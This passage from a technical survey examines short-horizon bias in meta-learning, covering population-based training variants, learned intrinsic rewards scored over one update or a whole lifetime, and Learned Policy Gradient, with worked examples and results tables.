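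How much longer the full run is than the test also matters. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes tuning step sizes on runs of 2.1 billion tokens (word fragments) and checking them on runs eight times as long. For most optimizers, the best step size carried over. In Wu and colleagues' online experiments, adaptation lasted 25,000 steps, 5,000 times as long as the look-ahead. A test one-eighth the length of the full run can still be too short for choosing an optimizer. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers and found that their ranking often changed during training.

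Older work on automatic step sizes contains milder examples. In *Probabilistic Line Searches for Stochastic Optimization* (2015), the constant step size with the best final result on MNIST and CIFAR-10 was not the one that looked best after 1,000 steps. The paper's line search, which allows for noise in its measurements, still came close to the best constant step size. A longer paper with the same title, *Probabilistic Line Searches for Stochastic Optimization* (2017), reports that training error often leveled off earlier with the line search than with ordinary SGD, especially on small batches. Short-horizon bias would look like this, though the test error was no worse.

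Even the end of a training run can be too early to judge a step size. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares language models before and after further training on examples of good answers. Models trained with a decaying step size scored best before this extra training, but those trained with a constant step size scored best after it.

Topollai and Choromanska used short runs to choose a warmup length for longer ones, without assuming that the same warmup would be best for both. Using only the first 32,000 steps, they fitted a formula for how the loss depends on warmup length and run length, then used it to predict the best warmup for runs of 50,000 to 128,000 steps. With the predicted warmups, the final loss was on average 0.0016 above the lowest loss among the warmups tested, compared with 0.0138 for a standard warmup of 1,000 steps.

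## Population-based training: greedy selection of learning rates

Short-horizon bias can also arise without a meta-gradient, when an outer loop trains many learners side by side, periodically checks which are doing best, and replaces the others with copies of them. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard et al., 2017) introduced a method of this kind, called population-based training (PBT). PBT tunes settings during training and, with enough hardware, takes no longer than one ordinary run. It has worked very well on some problems, but it often lowers the step size far too early.

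### How the population changes

PBT starts with a population of learners, called workers. Each has its own random initial weights and its own randomly chosen settings, such as a step size. The program then repeats four operations:

1. Every worker trains by ordinary gradient descent with its current settings.
2. After a certain number of updates, the program scores the workers and ranks them.
3. Each worker in the bottom 20% discards its weights and settings and copies those of a random worker in the top 20%.
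4. The program multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and training continues from the copied weights.

At the end, PBT returns the network with the best score. That network has usually trained under a changing schedule, because PBT changed the settings along its line of ancestors. The score doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can be a game score or a measure of translation quality.

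The selection interval, which is the number of updates between comparisons, acts as the horizon $K$. Suppose a worker's settings lower its score now and raise it three intervals later. If the drop puts the worker in the bottom 20%, a copy of another worker replaces it before the gain arrives. A worker in the middle of the ranking survives, so the effective horizon can be somewhat longer than one interval. Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledge that the method is "inherently greedy".

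### One selection round

The two-dimensional quadratic from the previous section can serve as an example. Suppose a worker has trained for 50 updates with a step size of 1. The mean square error is still 1 in the steep direction and has fallen to 366 in the shallow one, so the excess loss is 2.33. Now let two workers continue from these weights, one with a step size of 1 and one with a mutated step size of 0.5. Their expected losses at the next comparison depend on the selection interval:

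| Step size | After 10 updates | After 28 updates | After 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.54 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.55 | 0.84 |

With an interval of 10 updates, the worker with the lower step size wins because it has removed two thirds of the error in the steep direction. The losing worker has made more progress in the shallow direction, where its mean square is 300, compared with 331 for the winner. PBT replaces the loser with a copy of the winner, even though the loser would finish ahead, at 1.48 against 1.63, if both now decayed their step sizes over ten updates.

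The change is hard to undo in the next round. Ten more updates from the winner's weights give a loss of 1.65 with a step size of 0.25, 1.67 with 0.5, and 1.86 with 1, so a worker that mutates back to the original step size of 1 comes last. The worker with a step size of 1 would have won the first round if the interval had been 28 updates or more.

### Where PBT does well

Jaderberg and colleagues compared PBT with random search, which trained the same number of workers with randomly chosen settings that stayed fixed. On DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D tasks such as finding a goal in a maze, PBT raised the average score from 93% to 106% of human performance. The score rose from 147% to 181% on four Atari games and from 36% to 39% on small StarCraft II tasks. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) recounts that later systems using PBT reached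 human-level play in a Quake III team game and grandmaster level in StarCraft II.

An agent's data changes as it learns, and so do its best settings. On a maze task that requires memory, PBT gradually lengthened the stretch of experience the agent learned from at once. Jaderberg and colleagues also trained DeepMind Lab agents with PBT's final settings from the start, and these agents did worse than those trained with PBT. Copying weights also helps, because when one worker happens to explore well, others can build on its progress.

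PBT also tuned the step size of a translation model well, even though it compared workers every 2,000 updates in a run of 400,000. The step size started small, rose by three orders of magnitude and then decayed roughly exponentially, much like the hand-tuned schedule. It decayed faster than that schedule, but the translations scored slightly better. So a short selection interval doesn't always lead to a bad schedule.

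The random search baselines are easier for PBT to beat than a well-timed decay would be, though. They use fixed step sizes, so a schedule that decays too early may still improve on them.

### Early decay on ImageNet

Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) compared PBT with such a baseline in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet, and tuned only the step size. Each PBT experiment had 50 workers and selected among them every 2,400 updates, about two passes through the training images. Workers in the bottom quarter copied workers in the top quarter, then multiplied the step size by 0.5, 0.8, 1.25 or 2.

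The hand-tuned schedule warms up for five passes, then holds the step size constant except for tenfold cuts at the 30th, 60th and 80th passes. PBT began lowering the step size almost from the start. A worker following the hand-tuned schedule would have to survive about 15 comparisons before its first cut, against rivals that had already lowered their step sizes.

Dalibard and Jaderberg then took the schedule behind the best network in each experiment and trained a new network with it from scratch. These replays involved no copying or selection, so they tested the schedule alone. Over five experiments, PBT's schedules gave an average test accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 76.6% for the hand-tuned schedule. (The hand-tuned runs had some help from search too. Fifty workers tried different overall scales for the step size, and the best one counted.)

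### FIRE PBT

Dalibard and Jaderberg's remedy, FIRE PBT, judges some workers by how quickly their networks improve once the step size is lower. Its smallest version has 22 workers. Eight form a greedy sub-population that runs ordinary PBT and soon settles on a low step size. Another eight form a parent sub-population, and the remaining six are evaluators.

An evaluator copies a parent's weights and the best greedy worker's settings, then trains with them and records its accuracy every 200 updates. The faster it improves, the higher the parent's fitness, and PBT within the parent sub-population selects on this fitness. A high step size can therefore be selected even though it makes the parent's own accuracy worse. If the evaluator improves significantly faster than the greedy worker, the greedy worker copies the evaluator's weights. The resulting network has trained first at the parent's step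 size and then at the greedy worker's lower one. The 50-worker version has four sub-populations in a chain, which allows more stages.

Comparing rates of improvement takes some care, because a network usually improves faster when its accuracy is low. FIRE PBT finds the evaluator that started with the higher accuracy, and the point where the other one first reached that accuracy. From there it compares the best accuracy that each reached over the same number of updates. If $y_j$ and $y_k$ are the accuracies over these matched stretches, the fitness of parent $j$ is

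$$\text{fitness}(j) = \sum_{k} \left(\max y_j - \max y_k\right),$$

where the sum runs over the other parents in the sub-population that have an evaluator.

FIRE PBT assumes that if two networks have similar accuracy and train with similar settings, the one that improves faster will end up better. It also assumes that training curves are concave when the settings are fixed, meaning that improvement slows over time. It needs concavity when one curve lies entirely above another, so that there is no stretch where their accuracies match. In that case, it shifts the higher curve down and checks whether that curve still improves faster.

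The assumption about improvement rates holds in the two-dimensional quadratic. If two networks have the same loss, the one with more of it in the steep direction improves faster at a low step size and stays ahead. With three directions, the assumption can fail. Suppose one network has half its loss in a steep direction and half in a very shallow one, while the other has all its loss in a direction of intermediate steepness. The first improves faster initially, but the second overtakes it. In the ImageNet experiments, an evaluator had about 7,200 updates, or three selection intervals, to show a clear advantage. FIRE PBT's horizon is therefore longer than PBT's but still much shorter than the full run.

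On ImageNet, the schedules that FIRE PBT found with 50 workers gave 76.5% accuracy when replayed, which is indistinguishable from the 76.6% of the hand-tuned schedule. The schedules it found with only 22 workers gave 76.0%. FIRE PBT therefore removed nearly all of the damage from greedy selection, but it did not improve on the hand-tuned schedule.

Dalibard and Jaderberg also trained simulated bodies to move in the Ant and Humanoid tasks. They tuned the step size and a limit on how much the policy could change, and compared workers every 60 million environment steps in a run of 6 billion. In three experiments per method, FIRE PBT learned faster and reached higher returns than both PBT and random search. However, FIRE PBT itself needed some tuning. Parents had to train for a billion steps before evaluation, and Dalibard and Jaderberg chose this delay by checking how long the greedy sub-population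 took to settle.

All these methods require a lot of compute. A 50-worker ImageNet experiment used about 200 core-days on Google's TPU chips, compared with four for a single training run. A reinforcement learning experiment used 160 core-days on an older TPU and 160,000 CPU-days.

### Selecting at several intervals

In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) object that FIRE PBT makes a strong assumption about improvement rates. They argue that it is better to measure long-term performance directly than to rely on a proxy, so some workers should get more time before they are evaluated.

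Their method, MF-PBT, divides 32 workers into four sub-populations of eight, with selection intervals of 1, 10, 25 and 50 million environment steps. Within each sub-population, the bottom quarter copies the top quarter as usual. Workers in the third quarter can copy from other sub-populations if they find a better worker there. If that worker is in a slower sub-population, they copy both its weights and its settings. If it is in a faster one, they copy only its weights and take their settings from the best worker in their own sub-population. This stops the low step sizes of the fast sub-populations from spreading to the slow ones. Copying settings in both directions gave worse results.

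Doulazmi and colleagues tested MF-PBT on five simulated bodies, tuning the step size and a setting that encourages exploration. PBT selected every million steps. The table gives the average return after a billion steps, over seven runs with the highest and lowest left out:

| Task | Random search | PBT | MF-PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
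| Ant | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

After 50 million steps, PBT had matched or beaten random search on every task except Humanoid, but by a billion steps it was behind on four of the five. Over that period, its average return on Walker2D rose only from 3,822 to 3,870, while random search's more than doubled. Random search never selects during training, so its late lead is good evidence that PBT's early choices hurt its later performance. In one Humanoid run, PBT cut the step size so much that the agent stopped improving after 340 million steps. Doulazmi and colleagues explain that such agents can get stuck in habits that are hard to unlearn, like running on one leg.

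They also ran ordinary PBT with all 32 workers at each of the four intervals. The interval made a large difference. The best was 50 million steps on Humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah. Most of the longer intervals beat random search, so some selection during training was useful. MF-PBT matched or beat the best single interval on each task and usually learned faster.

Copying weights can hurt PBT even without greedy selection of step sizes. In another experiment, all workers kept the same default settings and copied only weights, and PBT still fell behind independent runs on some tasks. Repeated copying makes the population more alike, so if the early leaders are stuck, the other workers soon get stuck too. Jaderberg and colleagues had already found that all the final workers in their Atari and image-generation experiments descended from a single initial one. Adding workers does not necessarily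 help. On Humanoid, PBT did worse with 64 workers than with 32, perhaps because the larger population sooner found a strategy that scored well early but could not be improved much.

A more sophisticated method of choosing settings can make PBT greedier, much as Wu and colleagues found when they improved their outer loop. Some variants of PBT replace random mutation with Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past results and picks the settings that look most promising. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *To be greedy, or not to be*, compared five variants and found that the Bayesian ones tended to be greedier. This helped when short-term gains also improved long-term performance and hurt when they did not. According to Chebykin and colleagues, the returns of these variants are guaranteed to approach only those of the greedy schedule, although earlier papers had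 claimed that they approach those of the optimal schedule.

*Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025), by the same three researchers, adjusts the interval between selections automatically. Existing variants did best on Humanoid when they selected only every 10% or 33% of the run, and on Hopper when they selected every 1% or 3%. The new method starts with an interval of 1% and doubles it whenever progress stalls. It matched or beat the older variants even when each used the best of four intervals, and it lost much of its advantage when its own interval was held constant. These experiments used only eight workers. FIRE PBT came last, probably because splitting so few workers leaves sub-populations that are too small.

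### Language models

Xu and colleagues applied PBT to language models in 2026. Their method, Population-Based Post-Training (PBPT), trains eight copies of a model by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program or another model can grade, such as logic puzzles, mathematics and using apps. It mutates about twenty settings, including the step size, the batch size, the number of attempts at each task, the limits on how far the policy can move and the choice between two learning algorithms. On the puzzles, it also mutates how often each type of puzzle appears. Each setting has a 20% chance of changing at a mutation, usually by a factor between 1.1 and 1.5.

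Each time a learner gets a new validation score, the method compares it with the other learners at the same running time, and only those in the bottom quarter can change. A learner that is far behind the best one copies the weights of a stronger learner, mixes that learner's settings with its own and mutates the result. One that is moderately behind keeps its weights and only mutates its settings. After a change, a learner must wait at least 40 minutes before changing again, which is about 1% of the 66 hours that most runs lasted. Changes were less frequent than this limit allowed. In the puzzle run, the eight learners copied weights 82 times in total, about ten times each.

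Xu and colleagues compared PBPT with eight independent runs with the same hardware and training time. The table shows test scores in percent, averaged over the last fifth of training. The "selected" columns give the score of the learner that did best on the validation tasks.

| Benchmark | Independent, mean | PBPT, mean | Independent, selected | PBPT, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata (puzzles) | 75.4 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 78.1 |
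| Nemotron (mathematics, code and others) | 49.3 | 60.6 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| AppWorld, normal | 77.0 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 86.9 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 56.8 | 63.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 |

PBPT improved the average learner on every benchmark, but the selected learners matter more to someone who wants a single good model. Those gained almost nothing on the puzzles and did worse on AppWorld's challenge tasks. PBPT's advantage was much larger when all learners started with badly chosen settings, with PBPT averaging 76.4% on the puzzles and the independent runs 40.9%.

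To test whether PBPT's advantage came only from finding better settings, Xu and colleagues combined the final settings of the Nemotron population into one fixed configuration, mostly by taking medians, and trained eight new learners with it. These learners did better than the original independent runs but worse than PBPT. One likely reason they fell short of PBPT is that the best settings changed during training. In the puzzle run, the step size rose early and then fell, and the number of attempts per task tended to increase later, so settings from the end of a run may not suit its beginning. Taking medians may also have produced a combination that no learner ever used.

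Copying weights seems to matter at least as much. When learners on Nemotron could mutate their settings but not copy each other, they averaged 52.2%, much closer to the independent runs than to PBPT's 60.6%. On the puzzles, with well-chosen starting settings, copying without mutation did as well as the full method.

Xu and colleagues did not test whether PBPT is greedy. The step size rose early on, so PBPT did not cut it at the first opportunity, but the later fall could still have come too soon. The researchers did not vary the waiting time between changes or replay the schedule on a new learner. They also kept the step size constant in the independent runs, so they did not compare PBPT with a well-timed decay like the one that exposed the problem on ImageNet.

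## Learned intrinsic rewards: one episode or a whole lifetime

Learned rewards can also suffer from short-horizon bias, because an outer loop that scores an agent early tends to favor too little exploration. Two closely related methods show how much the scoring period matters. Both adjust a reward by meta-gradient, but one scores the agent after a single policy update, while the other estimates the agent's return over the rest of its lifetime.

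### A reward judged after one update

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, introduced a method called LIRPG. A neural network with weights $\eta$ produces a learned reward, usually called an intrinsic reward, and the agent trains on the sum

$$r_t + \lambda\, r_\eta(s_t, a_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the task reward and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the learned part. The outer loop scores the agent on the task reward alone.

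In each round the agent collects some experience and takes one policy-gradient step, from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, on the combined reward. The program then changes $\eta$ in the direction that would have made $\theta'$ collect more task reward. If $J$ is the expected task return, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\eta J = \nabla_{\theta'} J(\theta')\,\nabla_\eta \theta', \qquad \nabla_\eta \theta' = \alpha\lambda \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{i-t}\, \nabla_\eta r_\eta(s_i, a_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

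written for a single action $a_t$. The expression on the right describes how different learned rewards after $a_t$ would have changed the policy update. Multiplying by $\nabla_{\theta'} J$ shows whether that change would have helped. If making $a_t$ more likely raises the task return, the learned rewards that follow it go up.

Measuring $\nabla_{\theta'} J$ properly takes a new episode with the new weights. To save data, LIRPG reuses the old experience and weights each action by how much more or less likely the new policy is to choose it than the old policy was. The horizon is one update ($K = 1$), and that update is evaluated on experience collected before it. On Atari games, the agents trained for 50 million steps with 80 steps per update, so $T$ is about 625,000.

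Agents with the learned reward still outscored the same agents without it on all 15 Atari games, and by more than ten percent on nine. This comparison somewhat favors LIRPG, because Zheng, Oh and Singh searched over its extra settings for each game and left the ordinary agent at its defaults. They also trained agents to control five simulated bodies, with a task reward that arrived only every 20 steps. LIRPG used the same settings for all five, and it helped on four and hurt on one.

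Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, derives what a one-update rule amounts to for a simple learner that stores its preferences in a table. For a single decision, the gradient with respect to the learned reward of action $a$ is proportional to

$$\pi_a\Big(\pi_a A_a - \sum_b \pi_b^2 A_b\Big),$$

where $\pi_a$ is the probability of choosing $a$, and the advantage $A_a$ is how much more task return $a$ brings than the policy's average. The rule mostly raises the learned reward of actions that already do better than average. The factor $\pi_a$ also makes it very slow to change the reward of an action that the agent rarely tries.

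Such a reward can give the agent feedback between task rewards within an episode, which the simulated bodies needed. But it isn't trained to reward actions that lower the current episode's return while teaching the agent something useful for later episodes.

### Adding an exploration bonus by hand

When task rewards are very sparse, a one-update rule may not get started at all. If the agent has never collected any task reward, every advantage is zero and so is the gradient. Devidze deals with this by adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states,

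$$B(s) = \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{N(s)}},$$

where $N(s)$ is roughly the number of visits so far. The combined method, ExploRS, learns its reward with a horizon of one update and leaves the exploring to the bonus.

Devidze proves how much this helps in a stylized setting, a chain with the goal at its right end. With 20 states to the right of the start and 40 to the left, a simple learner without any added reward needs at least $2^{19}$ steps on average, or about 524,000, to find the best policy. A learned reward alone does not improve that bound. The bonus alone reduces the number to 1,240, and the two together reduce it to 62 or fewer.

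Devidze also tested a chain of the same size with a distractor on the left that gave a reward of 0.01, compared with 1 for the goal. Learned rewards without the bonus could lead the agent to settle for the distractor. The methods compared included a variant of LIRPG that didn't use the original meta-gradients. ExploRS did better than either the bonus or the learned reward alone.

The bonus works because its designer already knows that exploration is worthwhile, so the outer loop doesn't have to learn this. However, its size depends on the visit count, not on how much the agent can still gain. An outer loop can learn when exploration gains more reward than it loses only if its score includes the later episodes.

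### Scoring the rest of the lifetime

Zheng, Oh, Singh and five colleagues describe LIRPG's objective as myopic in their 2020 paper, which uses the lifetime return instead. In their method, each lifetime begins with a randomly initialized agent and a new task from a family of tasks. The agent trains by ordinary policy gradient on the learned reward alone. Only the reward function carries over from one lifetime to the next.

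The reward function is a recurrent network, which keeps a running memory of its inputs. It takes in the whole history of the lifetime, including the states, actions, task rewards and ends of episodes, and outputs a reward for the latest step. It can therefore reward the agent for going to an object the first time and stop once the agent has learned the object's value. LIRPG's reward depends only on the current state and action, so it can't make that distinction unless the state itself contains the history.

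The meta-gradient is

$$\nabla_\eta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ G^{\text{life}}_t\, \nabla_{\theta_t} \log \pi_{\theta_t}(a_t \mid s_t)\, \nabla_\eta \theta_t \Big],$$

where $G^{\text{life}}_t$ is the task reward from time $t$ to the end of the lifetime. The full derivative $\nabla_\eta\theta_t$ runs back through every earlier policy update. Zheng and colleagues cut it after $N = 5$ updates in all their experiments. In their smallest task an update uses four steps of experience, so an unroll covers about 20 steps, which may be as few as two episodes.

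To extend the score beyond the unroll, they train a second recurrent network, the lifetime value function $V_\phi$. It reads the same history $\tau$ and predicts the task reward still to come in the lifetime. The estimated return is

$$\hat G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n} + \gamma^n\, V_\phi(\tau_{t+n}),$$

which adds the rewards actually collected over the next $n$ steps to a prediction of the rest. The network learns by comparing its predictions with this same estimate, made a few steps later. (Methods that tune discount factors also use value estimates in the outer loss.)

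### What the value function repairs

An unroll of five updates leaves out later task rewards and the learned reward's effect on later actions. The lifetime value function accounts for those rewards, but the derivative still stops after five updates.

Suppose a learned reward at update 100 makes the agent more likely to go to a new object at update 103. That action falls within the unroll, and the value function can credit it with gains in much later episodes. But if the learned reward first changes the agent's behavior at update 110, the derivative omits the effect, however valuable the new behavior is. The method can therefore learn to encourage early actions whose benefits come much later, but it gets no direct signal about slow weight changes that affect actions only after the unroll ends.

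Truncation also affects the reward network's memory. The published code starts each unroll from a stored memory state and treats that state as a constant, so the meta-gradient does not train the network to store information that it will need only after the unroll ends.

Discounting limits the repair further. Zheng and colleagues use a discount of 0.99 per environment step in the outer loop, so a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its full value. This matters little in their smallest task, where a lifetime lasts at most 500 steps. In their largest task, a lifetime can last 500,000 steps, but the "lifetime" return mostly reflects the next few hundred. The value function's predictions can also be wrong, especially early on, when it has seen few lifetimes.

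### Random ABC

The smallest task, Random ABC, is a room of 5 by 5 cells with three objects, A, B and C. An episode ends when the agent reaches an object or after 10 steps, and a lifetime has 50 episodes. At the start of each lifetime, the program draws the reward for A uniformly from $[-1, 1]$, for B from $[-0.5, 0]$ and for C from $[0, 0.5]$. These rewards stay fixed for the whole lifetime.

B is never worth a visit. C pays 0.25 on average and A pays 0, so an agent that tries A first gives up 0.25 in expectation. But it can then compare the two. If C pays $c$, the average amount by which A beats it, counting zero when A is worse, is

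$$\int_c^1 \frac{a-c}{2}\,da = \frac{(1-c)^2}{4}.$$

Averaged over the possible values of $c$, this comes to 0.146, so an agent that knows both payoffs earns about 0.396 per episode instead of 0.25. The expected totals are:

| Episodes so far | Always C | A, then C, then the better one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 50 | 12.50 | 19.25 |

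Exploring in this fixed order has a net benefit from the fourth episode on, which comes from a minority of lifetimes with large gains. If A gives a reward of $-0.6$, the agent gets 0.85 less than it would from an average visit to C, but only once. If A gives 0.8, the agent gets 0.55 more than C's average in 49 of the 50 episodes, because it spends the second on C.

An outer loop that scores one episode at a time counts each of these outcomes once, so A looks worse than C on average. Devidze's formula leads to the same result for a one-update rule. With average payoffs of 0 for A and 0.25 for C, the gradient for A's learned reward is negative for any mixture of visits to the two. The outer loop would keep lowering the reward for trying A, even with perfect estimates. Under the lifetime score, exploring is still worthwhile with a discount of 0.99. Even if every episode took the full ten steps,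 the next episode would count for 90% as much as the current one, and exploring pays off over a long lifetime when that figure is above about 71%.

The right size for an exploration bonus also depends on what the agent has found and how many episodes remain. Suppose it tries C first and gets 0.5. Trying A next lowers its reward in that episode by 0.5 on average and raises it by only 0.0625 on average in each later episode, so the agent needs eight later episodes to break even. If C gives 0.1 instead, one later episode is enough. A bonus based only on visit counts would be the same in both cases.

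The learned reward captured the exploration strategy. Zheng and colleagues show a lifetime in which A pays 0.2, B $-0.5$ and C 0.1. The reward encouraged the agent to go to A in the first episode, C in the second and A again from the third onward. If the agent happened to visit C first, the reward encouraged it to go to A next. New agents trained on this reward came close to a hand-written strategy that tries A, then C, and then stays with the better one.

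### Lifetime return against episode return

To test the objective by itself, they trained the same kind of reward network with the return of a single episode in place of the lifetime return. They tried both objectives on four tasks:

| Task | Episodes per lifetime | Step limit per episode | Steps in five updates | Reported benefit from lifetime return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | 200 | 100 | 40 | No |
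| Random ABC | 50 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| Key-Box | 5,000 | 100 | 80 | Yes |
| Non-stationary ABC | 1,000 | 10 | 20 | Yes |

In Key-Box, the agent must fetch a key, which gives no reward, before it can open box A, B or C. The boxes' rewards follow the same scheme as the objects' rewards in Random ABC, so the agent may again have to accept a bad episode to find the best one.

Empty Rooms has a hidden goal that stays in one place for a whole lifetime. An agent loses only time by looking in an empty cell, and if it finds the goal, it collects the reward in the same episode. Scoring one episode therefore already favors searching, which probably explains why scoring the whole lifetime made little difference. Agents still did much worse here, as on the other three tasks, when the reward network saw only the current step instead of the lifetime's history.

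In Empty Rooms, the learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to go straight there. Two fixed exploration bonuses, a count-based bonus and a curiosity bonus that rewards outcomes the agent predicts badly, kept drawing the agent elsewhere after it had found the goal.

### Preparing for a change of task

In Non-stationary ABC, one of the objects A and C gives a reward of 1 and the other gives $-1$, and these rewards swap every 250 episodes. An agent that strongly prefers the object with reward 1 will keep going to it after the swap and receive $-1$ each time.

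The learned reward prepared agents for each swap in the objects' rewards. A few episodes beforehand, it turned negative for visits to the object that still gave task reward, which made the agents' choices more random. They recovered faster after the swap than agents trained on the task reward. An outer loop that scored single episodes would have counted only the reward lost before the swap, not the benefit of recovering faster.

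Cutting the derivative after five updates may explain why the preparation started so late. A looser policy helps mainly through the actions it takes after the swap, and the derivative links those actions to learned rewards at most 20 steps earlier, or a few episodes. Starting earlier might have been better, or it might only have wasted reward. Testing this would require a longer unroll, but Zheng and colleagues used $N = 5$ throughout. Their comparison of objectives is good evidence about the effect of extending the score, but it does not measure the harm that remains from cutting the derivative.

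### What grid worlds can show

All four tasks are small grids designed to require exploration, which makes the results easy to interpret. In Random ABC the best strategy is nearly known, so one can check whether the learned reward encourages exploration or merely speeds up training. The tasks vary in difficulty. Key-Box has more than 3 billion possible states, and agents trained on the task reward alone never learned to open a box.

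The grid-world results don't show whether the method is practical when lifetimes are long. Zheng and colleagues ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and updated the reward 200,000 times. For Random ABC, that is about 256 million environment steps, even though each lifetime lasts at most 500 steps. If a lifetime were as long as one of LIRPG's 50-million-step Atari runs, running 64 lifetimes to completion just once would take 3.2 billion steps.

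Agents learned faster on these grids with RL², which trains a recurrent policy over whole lifetimes and transfers the policy itself, than with the learned reward. But the learned reward was more portable. It still worked for agents with reversed movement controls, extra diagonal moves, or a different learning algorithm, while RL² did poorly with the reversed controls.

### Rewards learned over other horizons

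In *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024) moved from grids to a simulated robot arm and avoided truncation by not computing a meta-gradient. They trained the reward network as a reinforcement learning agent whose actions are the rewards it gives to a second agent. The outer loop treats the second agent's policy updates as part of an unpredictable environment. This is simpler and works with any inner learning algorithm, but the training signal can be noisier than a meta-gradient.

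Pappalardo and colleagues use a score that covers the whole lifetime, with each later episode counting for 90% as much as the one before. The score skips any task reward collected before the next policy update, since the learned reward can't yet have influenced it. But the lifetime is only 4,000 steps, or eight episodes, with two rounds of policy updates. Agents trained on the learned reward succeeded more often at reaching, closing a door and pressing a button than agents trained on a detailed hand-designed reward. Success was much lower on kinds of problem that the reward network had not trained on. Pappalardo and colleagues leave longer lifetimes to future work, so their result extends the evidence to robotics but not to long training.

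Some recent theoretical work goes to the opposite extreme and assumes that training always finishes. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) and *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both tune the parameters of a reward and define the score by the policy that is optimal for that reward. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the same target, but its experiments penalize falling short of the optimum instead of solving the inner loop at every step. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that training finishes, but tunes an agent's environment instead of its reward.

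A score based only on the finished policy has no short-horizon bias, but it doesn't measure how fast the agent learns. Two rewards with the same optimal policy get the same score, even if an agent needs a thousand times as long to learn from one of them. Most exploration bonuses would look worthless by that standard, because their value lies in getting the agent to a good policy before its training budget runs out.

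Working with language models pushes researchers back toward short horizons. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that learns to reward good reasoning steps. Solving the full nested problem would take too much compute, so the method alternates between updating the reward and training the model on it. The reward update doesn't differentiate through the training that follows, so it effectively looks ahead zero updates.

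One way to limit the damage from a badly chosen horizon is to restrict the form of the learned reward. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which also concerns language models, draws on potential-based shaping. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$ is

$$\gamma\,\varphi(s') - \varphi(s)$$

for some function $\varphi$. Over an episode the intermediate terms cancel, so the extra reward doesn't change which policy is best. A poor $\varphi$ can make learning slower, but an agent that trained to the optimum would end up with the same behavior. As Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out, this classical guarantee applies to a $\varphi$ that stays fixed during training. A reward that the outer loop keeps adjusting needs further conditions, and how fast it can change without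 destabilizing the agent is still an open question.

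## Learned loss functions and the length of training

When an agent trains on a learned reward, an ordinary policy gradient still turns that reward into weight changes. An outer loop can also learn this update rule, which determines how much more or less likely each action should become and sometimes what else the agent should learn to predict. Researchers have trained the same update rule with a score taken five updates ahead and with a score taken at the end of training. Comparing the two is one of the more direct tests of the effect of a short horizon.

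### Learned Policy Gradient

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) introduced Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). For each state, an LPG agent outputs its action probabilities and a vector $y$ of 30 numbers. In most hand-designed algorithms, the agent learns a value function, which predicts future reward. LPG gives $y$ no fixed meaning, and the outer loop learns how to use it.

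The rule works on stretches of 20 steps. At each step it takes in the reward, whether the episode ended, the discount factor, the probability of the chosen action, and $y$ for the current and next states. A recurrent network processes these from the last step back to the first, so later events can affect the update for earlier actions. It outputs two targets, a number $\hat\pi$ and a vector $\hat y$, and the agent's weights change by

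$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}\Big[\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the policy gradient with $\hat\pi$ in place of the return. The second term, weighted by $\alpha_y$, moves $y$ toward its target by reducing the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ between them. The rule never receives the states or actions themselves, so it can train agents in very different environments.

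The stated objective is the agent's return at the end of its lifetime. Backpropagating through a whole lifetime would take too much memory, so the outer loop evaluates the agent after every five updates and differentiates through only those five. Each update uses 20 steps from each of 64 parallel copies of the environment, or 1,280 steps in total. Lifetimes lasted 1 million to 30 million steps, or roughly 800 to 23,000 updates. The agent continues training from one five-update window to the next instead of restarting.

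The outer loop also has a value function, which the learned rule can't use. This function predicts the reward the current policy will go on to collect, so it extends the score beyond the 20 steps the agent has just taken. Unlike the lifetime value function of Zheng and colleagues, it doesn't predict how much the agent will gain from further learning.

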